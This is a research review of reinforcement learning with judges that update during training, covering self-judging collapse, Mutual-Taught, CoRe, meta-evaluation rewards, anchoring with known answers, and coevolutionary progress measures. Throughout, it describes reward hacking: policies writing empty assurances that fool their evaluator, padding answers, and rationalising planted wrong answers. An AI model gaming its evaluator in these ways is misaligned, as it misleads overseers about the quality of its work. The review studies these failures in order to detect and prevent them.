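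### Why small training sets escape

He and colleagues also found a setting in which self-judging did not collapse. They trained the same model with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the policy hacked the reward with 512 or more. The policy saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem run, so a lack of practice does not explain the stability.

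In a harder test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps no majority answer was correct, so the reward no longer measured correctness on the training problems, yet accuracy on the separate competition problems improved. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

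Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. Take a problem with two possible answers, + and −, and let the policy answer + with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. With three votes, training moves z on average in proportion to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive if + is already the likelier answer and negative if − is, so the policy's answer to each problem, taken alone, drifts towards whichever was likelier at the start. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues describes the same sharpening, and they observed it when they trained on single problems. In 22 of 25 cases, a right answer stayed right or a wrong one stayed wrong. But sharpening alone would leave the policy about as accurate as its initial majority votes, so it does not explain why accuracy collapses.

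Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. Write the z of problem i as $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and v is shared, for example a general leaning towards one answer. With N problems and learning rate η,

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of F over all the problems. The term for the individual problem shrinks as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The shared term does not shrink. At first it is close to zero, since some problems favour + and others −. But a small chance imbalance grows for as long as most problems remain undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, and adding problems keeps each one undecided for longer. The imbalance takes over once the number of problems passes roughly

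$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]},$$

where δ is the initial size of the imbalance, a is the initial value of |z|, and $F^\star$ is the largest value F can take. Beyond that point the policy gives every problem the same answer. Votes that used to reject this answer on many problems now reward it, which is masking in the strict sense.

Ding tested the idea on a small network that had to decide which of two sums of three digits was larger. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back restored the collapse. The theory predicted individual cases less well. Forecasts made from the network before it was trained on votes fell on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, and the errors were usually forecasts of too little collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) takes a similar approach to the early success of voting,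 examining whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a component. Errors that don't would presumably tend to cancel out.

The same network is the clearest example of displacement. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch, which stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. The network still became confident, but its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy fell to chance. Anyone checking only the balance of answers would have thought the problem was solved. However, the bonus was a fixed rule, so the experiment does not show that an updated judge would cause the same shift.

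### A judge trained to prefer the newer policy

Self-judging is a severe test of updating, because the judge has no existence apart from the policy. Mutual-Taught keeps them separate. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, start with a policy and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each and alternate between two steps:

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The policy then learns to favour a high-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one.
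2. The policies from before and after this update each answer a new set of prompts. The judge learns to score the newer policy's response, $y_t$, above the older one's, $y_{t-1}$.

The judge's loss is $-\log\sigma(r(y_t) - r(y_{t-1}))$, which has the same form as the discriminator's loss but treats the policy's latest output as the preferred one. The judge therefore learns to raise the score of whatever the policy has just started doing, whereas a discriminator would learn to lower it. If the new behavior is a hack, the judge is trained to score it as an improvement.

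The mathematics makes the danger plainer. With unlimited data, no filtering and a fully flexible judge, the loss is smallest when

$$r_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)} + \text{const}.$$

The score depends only on how much more likely the last update made the response, not on the response's true quality. Suppose the policy update perfectly maximised the old judge's score minus a KL penalty of weight β. The known solution is $\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\,e^{r_{t-1}/\beta}$. Substituting it gives $r_t(y) = r_{t-1}(y)/\beta + \text{const}$, so the new judge would rank every response to a prompt exactly as the old one did, errors included. Real updates do not match this solution exactly. They also have side effects, such as a change in tone, and the new judge would reward those too, whether or not they improved the answers.

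To guard against bad labels, Shi and colleagues save several versions of the policy during each update and keep the one that most often beats its predecessor. They also discard pairs in which the newer response scores much worse than the older one. Both checks use the old judge's scores, so a hack that the old judge overrates can pass both. They also start each judge update from the original reward model, which avoids this weakness and limits how far errors can build up. Their proof that the method converges assumes that the labels are right on average, which is the point in dispute.

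The results are much better than this analysis suggests. On AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 compares answers and the score corrects for length, the policy's win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, it rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. Three rounds of similar training with a frozen judge reached 47.2% on AlpacaEval-2 and 34.7% on Arena-Hard, despite using more of the data to train the policy.

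The judge improved as well. Its average score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. RewardBench does not use this policy's outputs, so a judge that had only learned to favour them should not have improved there. The updated judge was also better for training a different model, Mistral-7B, which reached a win rate of 46.8% on AlpacaEval-2, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original judge. The before-and-after pairs must therefore have contained some information about quality. One possible source is the policy, which may generalise from the old judge's scores in sensible ways that the judge had not.

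Some details fit the sceptics' account better. The full method of Shi and colleagues trains the judge on before-and-after pairs mixed with pairs labelled by the original judge. When they used only the before-and-after pairs, the judge's accuracy slipped slightly. Answers also grew about 15% longer on AlpacaEval-2 and 17% longer on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, but it fell slightly further with the frozen judge, so updating was not the cause. The main benchmarks also use a language model as the evaluator, which a policy can fool too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

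The most direct evidence of a limit comes from a longer run, in which Shi and colleagues divided the policy's prompts among four rounds. The win rate on AlpacaEval-2, as scored by GPT-4, rose from 34.7% to 41.0% to 44.9%, then fell to 40.3%. In that fourth round, the method's own judge still preferred the new policy's answers to its predecessor's 57.7% of the time. The judge therefore rated the new policy as better while GPT-4's scores declined, although the two were scoring answers to different prompts. Shi and colleagues stop training when the judge's preference falls below 60%, and this rule caught the decline because the preference had dropped from 65.1% in the round before. If the judge had learned to favour the newer policy more strongly, the rule would have let training continue.

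## The view that outside evidence decides the outcome

In the last round of the long Mutual-Taught run, the judge still preferred the newer policy while GPT-4's scores were falling. Another refit would probably not have helped, because the judge's new labels recorded only which policy had written each response. Su et al. and Wang et al. therefore care less about whether a judge is updated than about what it learns from. They argue that refitting helps if the new labels contain information about quality that came from neither the judge nor the policy. Wang et al. would also accept training a judge to attack the policy's exploits, but that still requires some way to identify them.

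A little probability makes the argument precise. Let q be the true quality of a response y, let s be everything the judge and the policy have learned so far, and let ℓ be a new label. If the label depends only on y and s, apart from random noise, then

$$P(q \mid y, s, \ell) = P(q \mid y, s).$$

Someone who had the response and could work out everything that follows from s would learn nothing about quality from the label. Majority votes and a judge's own scores are labels of this kind.

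However, the equation assumes a reasoner with unlimited time. A judge that reads a proof once may miss an error that it would find on the tenth reading, so a label based on ten readings can teach it something. New labels can therefore help by adding either outside facts or computation that the judge does not perform when it scores. Both count as external rewards for He and colleagues, who found preliminary evidence that rewards based on checking answers, which is often easier than producing them, avoid the collapse they saw with confidence and voting rewards.

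### Where new labels come from

Some of the methods described so far sort by the source of their labels as follows:

| Source of new labels | Examples | What a label can show |
|---|---|---|
| None outside the loop | Majority voting, Intuitor, Mutual-Taught | What the policy or judge already favours, or what the policy has just started doing |
| Reference outputs | The discriminator of Ye and colleagues, CoRe | Whether an output resembles the references |
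| Rule-based checkers | Cooper | Whether an answer passes the check |
| People | The Atari and robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, URPO | Which output a person prefers |

Many methods combine sources of evidence. CoRe, for example, also uses labels that rank some real videos above others. A separate language model is a borderline source of outside evidence, since it can contain information that the policy lacks, but its labels are only as reliable as the model itself.

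If a checker covered every training task, a developer could use it as the reward without a learned judge. In the Cooper experiments, the checker alone did almost as well as the updated judge. Anchors are most useful when they cover only part of the training data, so that the judge or the policy has to generalize from that part to the rest.

### CoRe's video judge

The most detailed ablation comes from Su and colleagues. Their generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and their judge scores the partly finished video in the generator's internal representation. Each training example has a text prompt, a preferred real video $x^+$, a less preferred real video $x^-$ and a newly generated video $\hat x$. If r is the judge's score, the judge minimises

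$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(\hat x)\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big).$$

The first term is the discriminator loss, with a real video in the teacher's place. A judge trained on that term alone could succeed by spotting a harmless trace of the generator, and its reward would push the generator towards realistic videos rather than good ones. The second term prevents this by making the judge rank real videos against each other. It also gives the judge something to learn when it can no longer tell generated videos from real ones. The judge takes ten such updates for each update of the generator.

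The generator minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\max\big(0,\; r(x^+) - r(\hat x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_k\Big(1 - e^{-\|z(\hat x) - z(x^+)\|^2/2h^2}\Big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{fm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}}.$$

- **The relative target** asks the generated video to score as high as the real one for the same prompt. Once it does, this term stops pushing.
- **The kernel term** pulls z, the features that the judge reads, towards those of the real video. The constant h sets how close counts as close.
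- **The flow-matching term** is the generator's original training loss on real videos, which keeps it from drifting far from them.

Su and colleagues compared CoRe with runs that used a frozen judge and with runs that updated the judge but gave the generator a different objective. In the latter, the generator aimed for a fixed score of 0.9 instead of the real video's score, and its objective had no kernel term. The main outcome was *dynamic degree*, the percentage of test videos that show motion.

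| Training | Dynamic degree (68.1 before training) |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 54.2 at step 500, 27.8 at step 1,000 |
| Updated judge, fixed target | 83.7 at step 350, 70.8 at step 400, 16.7 at step 450 |
| Updated judge, fixed target, lower learning rate | 89.7 at step 300, 77.8 at step 400, 19.4 at step 750 |
| CoRe | 86.7 at step 600 |

With the fixed target, updating the judge improved motion at first, but the generator later collapsed into making nearly still videos, and the collapse was worse than with the frozen judge. The generator's scores for smoothness and consistency between frames rose as this happened, because a still video is perfectly consistent.

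Su and colleagues call the fixed-target runs "unanchored", referring to the generator's objective. The judge in those runs still learned from the same labelled real videos as in CoRe, so its updates used outside evidence throughout. The collapse is therefore evidence against a simple version of the anchor argument, that good labels for the judge are enough to prevent collapse.

The reason seems to be that a weak judge does much less damage when the policy doesn't have to keep raising its score. The judge could barely separate real from generated videos and scored both at about 0.55. A target of 0.9 was out of reach, so every update pushed the generator further toward whatever the judge scored slightly higher. With the relative target, the push stopped whenever the target was met, which was already the case in 44% of generator updates.

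CoRe's success is also less certain than it appears from the table. Its results end at step 600, before step 750, where the slower collapse was recorded. CoRe also started from a checkpoint trained with the fixed target, and according to the described schedule, its own objective then trained the generator for only 100 steps. The fairest comparison is between runs that started from this checkpoint. After 100 more steps, dynamic degree was 56.9 with the fixed target and 69.4 with the relative target. Adding the kernel term raised it to 81.9 or 84.7, depending on the term's weight.

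The relative target thus kept motion at about its original level, and the kernel term produced the gain. That term is closer to imitation than to reward, since it makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of a particular real video. None of the runs paired a frozen judge with CoRe's full objective, so it is unclear how much updating the judge contributed.

CoRe scored lower than the original generator on some measures of quality. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4 and the consistency of the subject between frames fell from 96.4 to 92.9, although aesthetic quality rose from 60.3 to 64.5. The average of six such measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1, but the CoRe result behind that average does not match either of the full-objective runs that Su and colleagues list individually. Those two runs average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original generator. Results also varied between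 runs, with two frozen-judge runs having dynamic degrees of 54 and about 67 at the same step.

### Known answers for a few prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, came closer to testing outside evidence by itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the policy wrote a solution, an evaluator received the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the main version, the evaluator was the current policy, so it changed with every update.

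At first, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%, and the two methods stayed close across six trials. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances that the evaluator tended to accept, such as that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

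Adding more evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the current policy and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but the policy found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. Coste and colleagues did get an ensemble to work, but they used the lowest score instead of the average and added a KL penalty, so the two results are compatible.

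Rentschler and Roberts then gave the evaluator the correct answer for a random fraction of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run when the evaluator had answers for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

The evaluator was still the current policy in these runs, but it was not separately trained on the known answers, which appeared in its prompt. The answers could have helped in two ways. They made the rewards on those prompts accurate, which directly discouraged the empty assurances. Training on these better rewards also changed the weights that the evaluator shared with the policy, which may have improved its verdicts on the other prompts. Rentschler and Roberts favour the second explanation, but their experiment cannot distinguish it from the first.

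The direct effect could be large because of how the rewards were scaled. Suppose an evaluator that can see the correct answer gives a right solution a 99% chance of being correct and a wrong one 0.1%. The two rewards differ by ln(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9. An evaluator that has been fooled might give two wrong solutions 99% and 95%, and their rewards would differ by only 0.04. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by its standard deviation, so the prompts with known answers could dominate an update even when they were rare. Standard GRPO does divide, which would remove most of this advantage, so one percent may not be enough in other set-ups.

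Updating the judge mattered much less. In runs of ordinary length, Rentschler and Roberts saw little difference between using the current policy as the judge and using a frozen copy of the original model. They did not combine known answers with a frozen judge, so this study, too, leaves the benefit of updating an anchored judge unmeasured.

*RLVP* (2026) describes a case in which updating the critic made no difference. The task was to train an agent to follow rules of conduct, using either a fixed program that detected violations or a critic that was the same model as the policy. In the test, every attempt in a group failed the task, so only the penalties for violations could separate good attempts from bad. The program trained the policy successfully with every random seed. The critic caught every violation the program did, but the policy learned nothing from it. A frozen critic failed in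 the same way. Both critics failed because they wrongly reported violations about 6% of the time.

### A judge trained without preference data

Wang and colleagues support their call for outside evidence mainly with the URPO experiments, in which one model both wrote and scored responses. Lu and colleagues left out each type of training data in turn and measured how well the resulting model judged other models' responses on RewardBench:

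| Training data | Overall | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 50.8 | 65.8 |
| Maths and code, self-scored instructions | 62.4 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Preferences, self-scored instructions | 84.7 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| Preferences, maths and code | 85.2 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

The judge improved very little without preference data. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot become a reliable judge from self-generated rewards alone and needs human preferences to get started. When they train on all three types of data, they therefore use only preferences and checkable problems for the first 100 steps, before the model scores any of its own responses.

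But the rewards in the weak run drew on plenty of outside evidence, because the maths and code problems came with correct answers or tests. That evidence helped where it applied. The model's score for judging reasoning rose by 12 points, while its score for judging safety fell by more than 4. The result is better read as a sign that one kind of outside evidence does not replace another.

It also concerns the judge's accuracy, not reward hacking. Lu and colleagues did not report how well the policy from that run answered questions, so we don't know whether it exploited the poor judge that trained it. The best judge in the table, which achieved the 85.15 that Lu and colleagues highlight, did not train on self-scored instructions.

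### Anchors in larger training runs

Some larger systems include anchors in judges that change during training. The reports on these systems contain more information about their design than about the anchors' effects, because few compare the full method with a version that lacks the anchor.

Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, acts as its own critic on open-ended requests. It compares pairs of its responses against written criteria and turns the rankings into rewards. The critic first learns from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it on the policy's latest responses to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Moonshot hopes that keeping the critic accurate on these tasks will also keep it accurate on essays and advice. K2 did well on open-ended benchmarks, but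 its training included too many other things to attribute the results to this step. The URPO results give some reason to doubt that the accuracy carries over, since answer keys there improved how well the model judged reasoning but not safety. However, K2's critic starts from preference data, which the weak URPO judge lacked.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

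Under this reward, a verifier could still earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving it the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues closed this loophole with a second judge, called a meta-verifier. Mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from those scores to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the verifier's score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting scores. But the quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise was to be expected.

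As the proof writer improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and the verifier needed new labels. Shao, Luo and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score as its label.
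4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are dropped.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The new labels then came from the judges, so under a strict reading of the anchor argument they were no evidence at all. But they added the results of more computation, since many attempts find flaws that one attempt misses, and confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Human scores from earlier rounds still shaped both judges, and Shao, Luo and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts.

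If the verifier keeps missing a certain kind of flaw no matter how many attempts it makes, a proof with that flaw will enter the training data with a perfect score. Extra computation removes careless errors much more readily than systematic ones. This weakness does not seem to have badly hurt the finished system, at least on competition problems. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition.

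Outside evidence can also enter through the criteria instead of the judge's weights. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. A fixed language model graded each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Before training, a second model read search results on each question and wrote the first criteria. At every training step, that second model read the policy's latest answers and the documents the policy had found, then added new criteria. These included positive criteria that rewarded useful information the list had missed and negative criteria that penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

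To test whether the search results mattered, Shao, Asai and colleagues trained for 500 steps with different fixed lists of criteria. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on search results. Both versions gained about ten points on questions about scientific literature, which resembled the training questions, so the difference came from the other three benchmarks. Scores on all three fell by about two points or more with the criteria written from memory, but only one fell noticeably with the search-based criteria.

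Letting the criteria evolve added as much as two further points over fixed criteria, and the gap widened as training continued. The fixed criteria did not lead to collapse, so this is evidence that updating improves the reward, not that it prevents hacking. The gains did not depend much on using a stronger model. When Shao, Asai and colleagues used the policy's own starting model to write the criteria and grade the answers, the improvement over 1,000 steps was 4.4 points instead of 5.7. That model could still compare the policy's answers, which included facts the policy had found online.

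*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic for web programming that sees only the requirements and the code. During training, automated browser tests show which requirements the page meets, and the critic earns reward for correctly predicting these results without seeing them. Later it also earns reward when a revision based on its advice works better in the browser.

No such test exists for creative or general writing. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also rewards a critic for advice that improves a draft, but a language model judges whether the draft has improved. One of its rewards is 1 if the revision is better than the draft, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The structure is almost the same as in the web method, but the evidence is the judgment of another model, which may share the critic's preferences.

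### What an anchor cannot check

The main objection to relying on anchors is that an anchor corrects only the errors it can detect. Rentschler and Roberts showed this with perfectly accurate labels. They gave the policy each problem with its correct answer and rewarded it for reaching that answer. When they supplied a random wrong answer at test time, the policy usually produced reasoning that supported it, because it had learned to justify whatever answer it was given. The training rewards had not prevented this because they depended only on the final answer, not on the reasoning.

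The policy did better when the evaluator had no answer key and instead judged whether the solution followed logically from the question, whatever the answer. It resisted the planted answers and solved more than 80% of the test problems. The unanchored judgement covered something that the anchored reward missed, though it might still have become exploitable in a longer run, as the simpler question did.

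Rentschler and Roberts also tried adding an unanchored reward to an anchored one. They trained a model to answer questions about a text, rewarding it for matching the known answer, then added a reward for answers supported by the text. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test of whether models stick to a text that contradicts common knowledge, but fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on the kinds of questions used in training. Most of that loss came from one set of questions, many requiring counting or arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

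Detailed criteria leave gaps as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in medicine and science in which a language model checked answers against a fixed list of criteria. Stronger checkers greatly reduced the exploitation but did not end it. The trained models got better at including what the criteria required, but their answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Such a list rewards an answer for each point it includes, often with no penalty for adding something false. Language models also judged overall quality in these experiments, though the researchers had calibrated them against experts.

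Designers can add criteria against the faults they notice, but the new criteria have side effects. K2's critic penalises flattery of the user and explanations of why the response is good. Moonshot acknowledges that these rules also discourage expressions of doubt, so K2 may sound more certain than it should. Checkable tasks would not necessarily correct this, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it is expressed with appropriate caution.

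Human preferences are the broadest anchor available because people can judge qualities that no program can test, but a policy may learn to mislead people too. Collecting these preferences is also expensive, so most training will probably continue to depend on generalizing from checked outputs. The success with known answers for only 1% of problems may be a poor guide to how well that works. The policy in that experiment could not distinguish the problems with known answers from the rest, so those answers would sometimes expose any trick it used. A model like K2 can easily distinguish a mathematics problem from a request for advice, so it can learn to avoid tricks on the mathematics and still exploit the critic on the advice.

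## What a stable reward curve shows

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the reward stayed level when the judge was updated. With a frozen judge, it jumped as accuracy collapsed. A flat reward curve doesn't show that a run went well, because the curve could look the same in a run that went badly. The evidence that the updated run went well came from MATH500, for which Hong and colleagues had the correct answers.

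The difficulty is that the rewards at two different steps come from two different judges. Let $J_t(\pi)$ be the average score that the judge of step t gives to the responses of policy π. The reward curve plots $J_t(\pi_t)$, so the judge and the policy both change between one point and the next:

$$J_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) - J_t(\pi_t) = \underbrace{J_t(\pi_{t+1}) - J_t(\pi_t)}_{\text{policy changes}} + \underbrace{J_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) - J_t(\pi_{t+1})}_{\text{judge changes}}$$

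A flat curve means only that these two changes cancel. The policy may have gained 0.3 while the judge became 0.3 stricter, or neither may have changed. Developers can separate the two changes by saving old judges and rescoring responses with them, which takes little compute compared with training. But even the separated curves cannot rule out hacking, because the equation doesn't include true quality.

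### Subjective and objective fitness

Researchers who work on coevolutionary algorithms met this problem long ago. They call an individual's score against its current opponents its *subjective fitness*, and its quality measured independently of them its *objective fitness*. Richter (2015) explains in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* that the aim is to improve objective fitness, but the search can only use subjective fitness. In a co-evolving reward loop, the current judge's score is the subjective fitness and true quality is the objective fitness.

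In most real games nobody can compute objective fitness, because that would mean playing every possible opponent. Researchers therefore also study toy problems in which they know it by construction. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) credits Watson and Pollack with the name "minimal substrates" for such models. In a simple number game, each individual is a number, and a larger number is better. Richter calculates the subjective fitness of an individual s by comparing it with a random sample of μ opponents, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_\mu$:

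$$f_{\text{sub}}(s) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{obj}}(s) > f_{\text{obj}}(\sigma_i)\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 if s has the higher objective fitness and 0 otherwise, so subjective fitness is the share of sampled opponents that s beats. Now take two populations of two numbers each, and let every member of A play every member of B:

| What happened | A | B | A's average | A's wins |
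|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10, 13 | 11, 12 | 11.5 | 50% |
| Both improved | 50, 53 | 51, 52 | 51.5 | 50% |
| Both stood still | 10, 13 | 11, 12 | 11.5 | 50% |
| Both declined | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Both improved, B faster | 20, 23 | 31, 32 | 21.5 | 0% |

The win rate depends only on how the numbers in A compare with those in B, so adding the same amount to all four numbers doesn't change it. In the last row, A's average has almost doubled, but A loses every game.

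*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) points out that a graph of subjective fitness over time plots a different quantity at each generation. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls such graphs "effectively meaningless".

### The Red Queen and three kinds of progress

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that groups of species die out at a constant rate, even though useful adaptations build up over time. He proposed that predators, prey and competitors keep adapting too, so a species has to keep changing to hold its position, like the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller met the same problem in 1995 when they evolved simulated pursuers and evaders. Pursuers can become much better at chasing without catching more evaders, because the evaders are improving too.

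Cliff and Miller addressed this by taking the best pursuer of each generation after a run and playing it against the best evaders of its own and all earlier generations. They plot the results as a grid of shaded squares. If progress has been steady, pursuers beat older opponents by wider margins, and the shading changes smoothly. If the populations have been cycling, the grid should show diagonal bands.

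Real grids are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 of them in the literature. Eight showed smooth progress, four were largely uniform, and the other ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players and showed that the tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling or from random drift. The method is therefore more useful for recognising steady progress than for explaining why progress is missing.

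Thomas Miconi asked what "progress" should mean in the first place. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, imagines a player A who beats everyone except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but few people would call Z the better player. Whether one player is better than another depends on the set of opponents, and Miconi's later paper, *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), distinguishes three kinds of progress accordingly:

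- **Local progress** is better performance against current opponents.
- **Historical progress** is better performance against the opponents of earlier generations.
- **Global progress** is better performance against all possible opponents.

Selection directly favours only local progress. The same goes for a policy update, which raises the score from the judge of the moment.

Historical progress is more reassuring, but it does not guarantee global progress. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon discuss experiments in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved competing robots in two ways. Some robots faced the champions of all earlier generations, and others faced only recent opponents. The robots that trained on past champions became better at beating their own ancestors. But in the more complex settings they lost to the robots that had faced only recent opponents, apparently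 because they had adapted to the particular history of their own run.

Global progress can't be measured exactly, but testing agents against opponents from separate runs gives an estimate. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) describes such a test on simulated predator and prey robots trained with four algorithms, ten runs each. All four produced global progress in the long run, but only one did so without setbacks. Even that algorithm's champions had odd weaknesses. One predator was effective against most prey, but a certain prey could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. A good average against many outside opponents can therefore hide a simple exploit.

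Miconi's categories also don't separate beating opponents from doing the task well, and in reward learning the two can differ. A predator robot's task is to catch prey, so one that beats all possible prey is as good as a predator can be. But scoring well with a judge is only a proxy for the task. If the judges that developers are likely to train all share an error, a policy could make progress against every one of them and still get worse at the task.

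### What an ideal discriminator's score means

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) derive exactly what a discriminator's score measures under the loss that Ye and colleagues use. For one prompt with a finite number of possible responses, let $\tau_i > 0$ be the probability that the teacher writes response $i$, $\pi_i > 0$ the probability that the policy does, and $r_i$ the discriminator's score for that response.

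Two different responses i and j can meet in two ways: the teacher writes i and the policy writes j, or the reverse. With $d = r_i - r_j$, together they contribute

$$-\tau_i\pi_j \log\sigma(d) \;-\; \tau_j\pi_i\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau_i\pi_j\,\sigma(-d) = \tau_j\pi_i\,\sigma(d)$. Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$, the best difference in score is

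$$d = \log\frac{\tau_i}{\pi_i} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{\pi_j}.$$

One formula satisfies this condition for every pair at once:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi(y)} + c,$$

where c is the same for all responses to the prompt. The ideal discriminator thus measures how much more often the teacher writes a response than the policy does. The formula for the Mutual-Taught judge had the same shape, with the newer policy in the teacher's place.

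An example from Ma and colleagues shows how strongly the score depends on the policy. The teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the policy does the opposite. A then scores log 16, or about 2.77, above B, and training pushes the policy towards A. Once the policy also gives A 80% of the time, the two answers score the same, even though A is as good as before. When the two distributions match, every response scores c, so the reward is flat.

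The discriminator can add any constant c to all its scores for a prompt without changing its loss, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. GRPO removes this shift when it subtracts the group's average, but a plot of the raw reward includes it. The curve can therefore drift up or down even if neither the policy nor the score differences have changed.

A better quantity to plot is the gap between the teacher's average score and the policy's, because c cancels. For an ideal discriminator the gap has a simple meaning:

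$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

The gap is zero only if the policy matches the teacher exactly. In the example, it starts at 1.66, falls to 0.42 when the policy gives each answer half the time, and reaches zero when the policy gives one answer 80% of the time, as the teacher does. If developers had an ideal discriminator, a gap that fell to zero and stayed there would prove that the policy imitated the teacher perfectly.

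### A weak discriminator gives the same curve

Real discriminators are not ideal. Suppose one can detect only the length of a response. The same derivation then applies to lengths, so its best score is the logarithm of how many times more often the teacher writes responses of that length than the policy does. Now suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the policy 30%, but their answers have the same mix of lengths. Every response scores c and the gap is zero, as it would be if the policy imitated the teacher perfectly. Something like this may have happened to Su and colleagues, whose judge scored real and generated videos about equally in runs where the generator collapsed.

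A steady gap above zero is no easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues repeated the method of Ye and colleagues with a policy of 7 billion parameters. Before each of 748 updates, they checked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a fresh one from the policy. It did so 89% of the time on average. The policy and discriminator might both have been improving, or neither might have changed much. The figure fell below 50% at six checks, with a low of 41%. The policy might have found an exploit at those points, or its answers might have briefly become hard to tell from the teacher's. Ma and colleagues caution that the measure describes the policy and discriminator together.

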